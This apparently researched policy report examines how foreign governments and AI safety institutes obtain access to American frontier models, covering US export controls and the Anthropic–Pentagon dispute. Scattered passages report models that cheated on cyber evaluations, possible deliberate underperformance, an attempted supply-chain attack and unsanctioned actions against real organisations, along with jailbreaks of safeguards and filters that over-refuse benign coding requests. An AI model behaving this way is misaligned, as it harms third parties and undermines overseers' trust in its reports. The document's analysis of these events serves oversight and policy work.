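# How much leverage governments outside the United States have over access to American AI models

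## Who is asking for access, and to what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them. These models can find flaws in software, help with biological research and work for long stretches with little supervision, so governments want to know how they could be misused. Several governments have set up a safety body, an organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Safety bodies outside the United States have to judge models that their governments neither own nor host. Each model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, normally stay there too.

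Most access is voluntary, meaning the developer has no legal duty to grant it and can withdraw it. If a developer refuses, a foreign government's ability to respond depends on its leverage, which is its ability to make sharing the model better for the developer than refusing, by offering a benefit or threatening a penalty. How much leverage the government needs depends on what it is asking for. News reports that a country "has access" to a model can refer to very different arrangements.

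### The safety bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the first organisations of its kind. Ten other countries have since set up their own, often with British help (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The table covers the six most relevant bodies, including the American one.

| Body | Founded | Where it sits | Legal power to compel access |
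|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No |
| AI Office (European Union) | 2024 | European Commission | Yes |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | No |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | A public research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT | No |
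| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (United States) | 2023, renamed 2025 | Department of Commerce | No |

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and in autumn 2026 it lost early access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back.

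The AI Office is the exception in the last column, because the EU AI Act lets it demand information and run its own evaluations. But developers are reluctant to be open with the AI Office because it is a regulator, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out, and can act on what it finds.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, but its parent, the Commerce Department, also administers export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary used those controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models. Developers presumably keep that in mind when deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI. None of the foreign institutes is backed by a comparable power.

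### Levels of access and their risks

Testers may want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether its safeguards hold under attack, whether it deceives users or cheats on tasks, or how much better a malicious person does with its help than without. Each question calls for a different depth of access, and deeper access generally gives an outsider more to lose, leak or steal.

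Hurel and colleagues tried to map this trade-off. Between October and December 2025 they ran three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and they drew on 39 experts. Their matrix rates types of access (querying a model, reading its internals, changing them and so on) against risks such as theft of the model, bypassing of its safeguards and stolen logins. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps appreciably, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect. The ratings don't measure how bad the attack would be.

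The matrix is a reasonable but rough guide. Google funded the work, and the paper calls its ratings indicative. It also covers only private evaluators, not government regulators. A state laboratory may guard secrets better than a small research firm, but its government may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, which gives a developer an additional concern.

**Ordinary use.** At the shallowest level, the tester has the same access as a customer, sending requests through an interface and reading the replies. This is enough to probe safeguards from the outside and measure many everyday abilities, but it can be a poor way to measure dangerous ones. Anthropic's general-release models, called Fable, automatically pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, as the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. A tester who asks Fable 5.2 to attack a network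 may therefore end up grading an older system. When Anthropic tested the first of these models, Fable 5, with its filters set to block such requests outright, the model made no progress on offensive hacking tasks. This is evidence that the filters work, but a government can't use it to judge what the model could do without them.

The matrix rates the risk from ordinary querying as high for bypassing safeguards and medium for theft. Theft here means distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. But every paying customer can try the same thing, so once a model is on sale, one more government account adds next to no risk.

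**Pre-release use** lets a tester try the model while the developer can still change it, though the tester may see no more of it than a customer will. The launch of Fable 5 shows why this is useful. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards in all areas, and over 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. But AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". A developer would much rather learn of such a weakness from a government laboratory before launch than from criminals afterwards.

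RUSI's analysts warn against treating early access as better in itself, because they consider tests before deployment too limited to establish how a model will perform in real operations. That seems right, though it supports also testing after release more than it counts against testing early. The matrix has no separate rating for timing, even though timing affects the risk. An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and its safeguards may be unfinished. A login that is stolen, or that still works after the test has ended, is worth more when hardly anyone else has access to the model.

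To find out what a model could do for someone who had broken its safeguards, a tester needs a version that doesn't refuse. How much the results differ between the guarded and less guarded versions depends on the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9%. The gap should be much wider on attack tasks, which trigger the filters far more often.

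The closest entry in the matrix is permission to alter a model, which has a high risk rating for both bypassing safeguards and weaponisation. A developer can avoid part of that danger by running the version without safeguards on its own machines and letting testers only query it, so that they can't copy it. Misuse is harder to rule out, because anyone who steals a tester's login gets access to a model that will help with an attack.

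Harm can also occur without theft. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that others rely on. Hurel and colleagues' matrix excludes such accidents because they deliberately concentrated on risks that come from people, but a developer deciding whether to hand over an unguarded model has to consider them.

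**Visible reasoning.** Current models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, and a developer can show a tester the raw steps, a summary or only the answer. The steps help testers explain a result. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who sees only the score can mistake cheating for success. The steps can also give testers a hint about whether a model was unable to do a dangerous task or held back.

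Developers guard their models' reasoning steps mainly because they are excellent training material for competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic began restricting how new accounts could edit earlier parts of a conversation, to block a known trick for extracting its models' thinking. A safety body that requests raw reasoning is therefore asking for material the company is trying to hide from everyone else.

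**Documents on safeguards.** Developers also hold threat models, results of their own tests and descriptions of how their filters work. A small team can use these to aim a short test at the most likely weak points and check a company's claims against its evidence. The matrix rates evaluation data and results high for accidental exposure and medium for bypassing safeguards, since a list of known weaknesses is as useful to an attacker as to a tester. Anyone who has copied a document still has it after their login is revoked.

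Full access to a model's **weights** lets a tester watch its internal activity as it works, or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability comes out. Hurel and colleagues think this level of access probably gives the most accurate picture of risk, but they also give it the worst risk ratings. They rate reading the weights as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. They rate permission to change the weights as high risk for manipulation, safeguard bypass, weaponisation and access that persists after it should have ended, and rank it as the riskiest type of all. In 2023, after Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, the complete model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

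Access to the weights gives a government leverage that the other levels of access do not, because a government with its own copy could keep testing the model regardless of what the developer or Washington later decided. That gives both of them a strong reason to refuse. A compromise is to let testers examine the weights inside a sealed environment that allows no export. This removes much of the risk of theft, and if the developer runs the environment, it can still cut off access.

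There is no agreed rule on which of these levels of access a safety body should get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to unguarded versions where appropriate, but does not define "sufficient". In practice, each body negotiates access with each company.

### Testing is different from cyber defence

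News reports often conflate two kinds of request. A safety body wants to examine the model itself, while a bank, telephone company or national cybersecurity agency may want to use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers exploit them. RUSI distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, and Anthropic's restricted models became famous because of the last group.

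Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to defenders, with up to $100 million in usage credits. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

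At the start of June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It did not publish a list, but SecurityWeek found several companies that had announced they were taking part, including BT of Britain and Hitachi of Japan.

BT's place in the project may well make British telephone networks safer, but it doesn't show the British government whether the model's safeguards work or what the model would do for a hostile user. AISI tested Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations, but the testing didn't directly make anyone's software safer. In the UK, AISI both runs the tests and works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use such models. In the EU, separate organisations do these two jobs. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, has an obvious defensive use for a model like Mythos, but the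 AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and giving one of them access doesn't give it to the other.

Defenders and safety bodies also differ in what they can offer a developer. Defenders are customers or potential customers, and they help the developer show that a dangerous model does some good. A safety body may report unwelcome findings, and if it offers anything in return for access, it offers expertise.

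### The Mythos models in order

Anthropic released four generations of restricted models in 2026. From June, each Mythos model had a Fable version for general use, which was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

| Date | Restricted model | General-release twin | Who could use the restricted model at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | None | Project Glasswing partners and other selected organisations |
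| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | A set of vetted US organisations |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | Vetted organisations, by application |

Some reports confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by date. Reports from April or May concern the Preview. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, the same day the public first got a model of this class, under the name Fable 5, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Three days later, the export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both new models for all customers. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only after the US government had approved, and it did so for "a set of US organizations", in the words of its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

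The September release followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Foreigners could buy Fable 5.1 immediately, but they had to wait for Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic coordinated with the US government on extending access to more partners in the US and abroad.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, a standing scheme through which security teams apply for one of three tiers of access, and said that the Glasswing members would move into it. Mythos 5.2 has been available to applicants since its launch through that programme and a similar one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both programmes vet people who want to use a model for their own work. A safety body that wants to test the next model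 before its release must still arrange that separately with the company.

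## Why developers share models with governments, and why Washington comes first

A developer that lets a government test a model before release spends staff time and gives up some secrecy. The largest American developers have done it anyway. Their decision is easiest to understand by comparing what a company gains from sharing with what it loses.

### The decision to share

The most obvious gain from sharing a model is the tester's help in finding flaws. That help is worth whatever the company would have paid to find the same flaws another way, or would have lost if criminals had found them after launch. Sharing can also improve the company's reputation, because the company can tell customers and investors that a government laboratory has examined the model. It can earn the goodwill of that particular government, which might later buy the company's products, for example. If the government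 can fine the company or keep the model off its market, avoiding that penalty is another gain. AISI has no such power, so sharing with it brings no gain of this kind.

On the other side, staff have to set up accounts and answer the testers' questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Delay probably costs more, because a company that waits for results or has to fix what the testers find loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. Leak risk is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do, so it rises with the depth of access. Disclosure matters when the tester is a regulator or might pass its findings to one, because the company could be handing over evidence for a later fine. Displeasure in Washington covers whatever the US government might do to a company that shows a model to foreigners against its wishes, weighted by how likely it is to do it.

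The example below uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. A developer is deciding whether to give a foreign safety body with no legal powers two weeks of access to an unreleased model. Companies presumably don't make this calculation formally, and even they would have to guess several of the values.

| Entry | Invented value, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Tester's help | +4 |
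| Reputation | +1 |
| Goodwill of that government | +1 |
| Penalty avoided | 0 |
| Staff time | −0.5 |
| Delay | −2 |
| Leak risk | −1 |
| Disclosure to a possible regulator | −0.5 |
| Total before counting Washington | +2 |

The company shares its model because the total is +2. Suppose its executives come to think there is a 5% chance that sharing will annoy US officials enough to cost the company $60 million, say through a lost contract. That adds an expected cost of $3 million (5% of $60 million), and the total falls to −1. The company now refuses to share, even though the testers are as good as before and the executives see a 95% chance that sharing would not lead to this loss.

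The total before counting Washington is $2 million. Dividing it by the possible loss gives the probability at which the decision flips, which is about 3.3% for a loss of $60 million and 0.1% for a loss of $2 billion. So if the possible loss is large enough, US officials hardly have to threaten anything, because it is enough for the company to be unsure how they would react.

The foreign government can also change the company's decision by making up slightly more than the missing $1 million, without matching the $60 million threat. If it finished testing in a few days and cut the cost of delay from $2 million to $0.5 million, the company would share again. But this works only while the expected US penalty is small. If the chance of losing the $60 million were 50%, the expected cost would be $30 million, and faster testing would not change the company's decision.

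### Outside options

Even when a developer and a government both want an agreement, they have to settle how long the testing lasts, which version of the model the testers get and how much of its reasoning they see. Bargaining theory predicts that the side with the better outside option (what it has if the talks fail) will get better terms.

In the simplest form of mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining model, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of the value the agreement adds. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points in total, and without it the developer and the safety body would have 2 points each. The agreement adds 6, so they end up with 5 each. If the developer would instead have 6 points without an agreement, the agreement adds only 2, and the developer ends up with 7 and the safety body with 3. The developer gets more in the second case because it has less to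 lose by walking away, even though the safety body offers the same thing in both.

The prediction about who does better still seems right for access, even though real negotiators rarely split things evenly and nobody can put an exact value on a fortnight with a model. If a developer can't agree with AISI, it can launch on the planned day and rely on its own tests, private evaluators and CAISI. AISI can wait and use the model as a customer would, which is tolerable if the model is on general sale. But AISI couldn't simply buy access to Mythos 5.1, which was restricted.

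A developer is in a weaker position than its own government. If it refuses a voluntary request, the government may be able to order it to comply, as RUSI noted after the June export directive. The developer can then sue, which takes months, or move abroad, which would mean moving its staff and much of its computing.

Washington can also influence talks it takes no part in. A possible US penalty makes an agreement with a foreign government worth less to the developer. If the developer would then do better with no agreement, the two sides have nothing left to negotiate, however skilled the foreign officials are.

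### What Washington can offer and withhold

The US government first got access to models by agreement. In August 2024, under President Biden, its testing institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. Under President Trump, the institute became CAISI and renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

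On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. AISI's figure of 30 counts models, not evaluations, so the two totals aren't comparable. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part.

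The new agreements fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, but they came four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that officials were increasingly alarmed by that model's hacking abilities. In June an executive order went further and asked developers to let the government preview their most capable models before anyone else.

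Developers give CAISI this deep access even though it cannot compel them to. Its technical work may be useful to them, but a developer that deals with CAISI is also dealing with a government that matters to it in at least five other ways.

The government is a **customer**. Shortly before the May agreements, the Pentagon reached deals with seven AI companies to use their models on its classified networks. Such sales are small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its $200 million Pentagon contract of July 2025 equals just over 1% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at $16.8 billion. RUSI's analysts think the relationship is worth more than the sales themselves, because giving the government early access can help a company win later contracts and keep rivals out.

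The US government is also a security partner, and can have intelligence on foreign hackers and weapons programmes that a company cannot lawfully obtain. Anthropic developed its scheme for vetting life-science users with the US government, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Without such help, a developer would find it harder to decide whom to trust with a restricted model.

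Washington is a **regulator**, and Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

It is an **export licensor**. The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, which made it hard to cut off foreigners alone.

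Lastly, the United States is the developers' **home jurisdiction**, which makes its other powers harder to escape. The European Commission can fine a company and keep a model out of Europe, but the company can still sell elsewhere. The June order removed Anthropic's two newest models from every market at once, including the American one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence of how the US government can hurt a developer that displeases it comes from a dispute unrelated to foreign testers. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and months of talks failed. In February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier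 whose products could endanger the military's systems.

The designation was narrow as written. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He had a strong reason to reassure them. But Hegseth had implied, as Anthropic complained in an earlier statement, that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic.

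Uncertainty about how broadly to read the government's actions threatened Anthropic's revenue. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Rao's estimate accounted for how likely each customer was to assume the broadest reading. The Pentagon contract was worth only $200 million, so nearly all of the forecast loss had to come from other customers.

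The courts have been slow and divided. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and in August a judge in San Francisco struck down the one made under one of those laws as "unlawful retaliation", in the words of Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

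Four weeks later the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). By June, the Pentagon had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. Also in June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the government kept defending the designation in court.

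Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, the company warns of "significant reputational harm" no matter how the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

It is hard to know how much the dispute cost Anthropic. The company puts the figure in the billions, but it is a party to the lawsuit. Its revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He mostly blames unpopular models and stronger competition, not the Pentagon. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but nobody outside the company can check. Most of Anthropic's fights with the White House also improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire, Semafor reported in June.

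When a developer decides whether to share a model, the fear of a loss matters as much as the loss itself. With $2 billion at stake, the developer in the invented example would refuse a foreign tester if it saw more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking Washington. Other companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. RUSI's analysts observed that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and pursued their own deals with the national security establishment. They also argued that a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse the government's next "voluntary" request, especially when it has no industry-wide standard on access to cite.

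The comparison is limited because Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon something it badly wanted, over the use of weapons. Letting a close ally test a model is a much smaller offence, if it is one at all. The dispute shows that the penalty could be large, but how likely it is depends on whether US officials have objected to the sharing.

### Reasons to share abroad anyway

For most of AISI's existence, working with it apparently did not cause developers trouble in Washington. When Microsoft announced its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, it said in the same statement that it had signed a similar one with AISI. It would hardly have announced the two together if it had expected the British agreement to cause problems with the US government.

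Foreign testers have also proved useful. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. CAISI would probably have caught some of these anyway, so only the rest are a gain from adding a second government tester. But different teams try different attacks, so a developer whose model could be attacked from anywhere has good reason to want more than one team testing it.

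Commercial trust also matters. A bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Tokyo may prefer a model that someone other than the American government has examined, and may hesitate to depend on one that Washington can switch off. RUSI's analysts expect repeated restrictions to push foreign customers towards national projects and Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Developers seem to take this seriously. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. In 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer. The job covers relations with Washington and with the many countries where Anthropic is expanding, according to Japan Today's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Those duties may sometimes conflict.

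### Fear of Washington or the company's own caution

When a developer refuses a foreign tester, outsiders see the refusal but not the reason. The developer may fear Washington's reaction, but it may also worry about leaks, have a tight launch schedule or doubt the tester. Its own explanation is weak evidence, because blaming the government may be more convenient than admitting that it distrusts an ally's laboratory. It is more useful to compare cases in which one possible cause changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

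The first such comparison comes from the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. In the same week, AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, which OpenAI classed as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. If the US government had been blocking all British testing, AISI should not have had Astra either, so the comparison seems to support the explanation that Anthropic acted out of its own caution. Anthropic had a possible reason to be cautious, because Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real organisations during AISI's testing that summer, but no public evidence shows that this was why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

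But Anthropic had much more to fear than the other company from annoying Washington again, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court and had been through the June shutdown. It had also released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations while keeping it from a British government laboratory that had tested its earlier models. A company worried mainly about leaks would not obviously limit access to American organisations. Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government on wider access but no concerns about AISI. Withholding the model looks more like deference to Washington than general caution, though the evidence is thin.

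The evidence from later that month is better. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarised reports that neither company would give AISI the new models. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had been willing to let AISI test Astra. It is hard to think of a worry about leaks or AISI's competence that would have arisen at OpenAI in that time, and at Anthropic too, just as the White House made its request.

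However, a senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, the policy may already have applied to Astra, and OpenAI may have been free to share it because the US had finished its review. The contrast with Mythos 5.1 would then be less informative, since the two models could have been at different stages of review.

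According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble. The reversal removed the American objection but not the problems of leaks, staff time and delay. If a developer resumed early sharing soon afterwards, Washington had probably been the obstacle. If it still refused, it had its own reasons.

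## How the US government can block or delay access abroad

US officials have four main tools for keeping a new model from foreigners. They can ask the developer to hold it back, examine it first under a voluntary scheme, use export licensing to limit who may receive it, or order the company not to export it without a licence. Only the last two are legally binding, but a company that fears the US government may comply with the others too.

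| Tool | Legal basis | Who uses it | Whom it binds | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | None | The White House or a department | Nobody | The developer can refuse, but there is usually no legal decision to appeal |
| First review | Executive Order 14409 and an unpublished framework | Several agencies, with the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models qualify | Nobody by law | The developer can stay out, but the order creates no rights that a court could enforce |
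| Licence condition | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Commerce Department | The exporting company, which must then turn away unapproved customers | Ask Commerce to change the terms, or sue |
| Export-control order | The same law and regulations | Commerce Department | The company that receives it | Sue, arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers |

The US government can restrict access to a model by asking the company to limit it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 officials asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, told the government who the partners were, and called the arrangement a "short-term step". It had no legal duty to agree, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced its main competitor to switch off two models. The White House's September request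 to keep new models from AISI was also informal. A foreign safety body has no obvious way to contest such a request, because officials make it to the company and may never put it in writing.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on 2 June that called for a more regular procedure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design it, with the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA leading the work.

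The procedure starts with classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. The agencies choose a threshold, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models reach it. Those models are "covered frontier models". The tests concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

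A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, whose early use of the model is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a trusted partner or mention allied governments. AISI could therefore count as a trusted partner, in which case it would get access after the US government. It could also fall outside the scheme, because it wants to test the model rather than use it to defend infrastructure such as a power grid. The order would then not stop a developer from sharing the model with AISI on the first day. RUSI's analysts took the stricter view that the US preview comes before access for any other organisation or country. The September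 request shows that the White House also took that view, at least for a while.

The US review can last at most 30 days, but that could use up most of the time available for foreign testing. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 October and plans to launch it on 2 November. If the review takes the full 30 days, a foreign tester gets the model on 31 October and has two days to test it before launch. To give the tester two weeks, the developer would have to postpone the launch or persuade the US government to finish early.

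Even two days of access before a launch would be useful. AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that its testers had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 "within a few hours of access", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The jailbreak worked on single questions, and after two more days the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. But with only two days left before launch, the developer would have hardly any time to fix what the testers found.

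The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. But as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor notes, this part of the order does not address export controls, and a model that the NSA has found to be unusually good at hacking is a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers for the review may therefore give the government evidence for restricting its model.

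On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it and that only the companies that may take part know the details. Foreign governments therefore can't look up whether it restricts sharing with them.

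### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could also act without the voluntary scheme. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Anthropic has since confirmed that this report prompted the department's action. Some observers had suspected the British tests, because AISI had announced its own partial jailbreak that week.

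At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. "Foreign person" covered foreign companies, foreign governments and anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, even if they lived in California and worked for Anthropic. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

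The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. This cut off even its customers in the United States, most of whom were presumably allowed to keep using the models. Anthropic's older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

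### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Axios, which had seen the letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". This was technically an exemption, not a licence with conditions, but it worked in the same way because the government decided customer by customer who could use an American company's product.

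The second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, which returned only after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a third letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Users worldwide could buy Fable 5 again from 1 July. SC Media UK attributed its return to a new system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic's account describes a new filter and no such system. The filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

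Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this. But it made these commitments while its best products were, or had just been, off the market, so they were voluntary only in a loose sense.

Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Commerce no longer required a licence for either model, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations. It continued to "coordinate with the government" about its other partners, including the foreign ones, and gave no date for restoring their access. Two months later it released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations first, and ENISA still had no access to it in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1,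 the FT reports*. The legal barrier had lasted 18 days, but informal coordination was then enough to keep the restricted models from many of the same people.

### Foreign safety bodies had no exemption

Lutnick's first letter made no exception for allied governments or their laboratories. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that the organisations approved in the second letter were all from the United States. AISI tested Mythos 5 that summer, but it could have done so before or after the 18 days, so the test isn't evidence of an exemption.

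Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but learned in June that access was no longer possible. Some other members of the project kept the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover. The directive therefore did not directly require every loss of access, and Anthropic did not explain how it chose who kept it.

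Because there was no exemption, Anthropic would also have needed a licence to let AISI test Fable 5's new safeguards before 30 June. AISI had got further than most in breaking the old ones. CAISI did test both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Whether the directive was legal

The Commerce Department has long sent private letters telling individual companies that a particular export needs a licence. It has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. It had not previously used one for access to an AI model.

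The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

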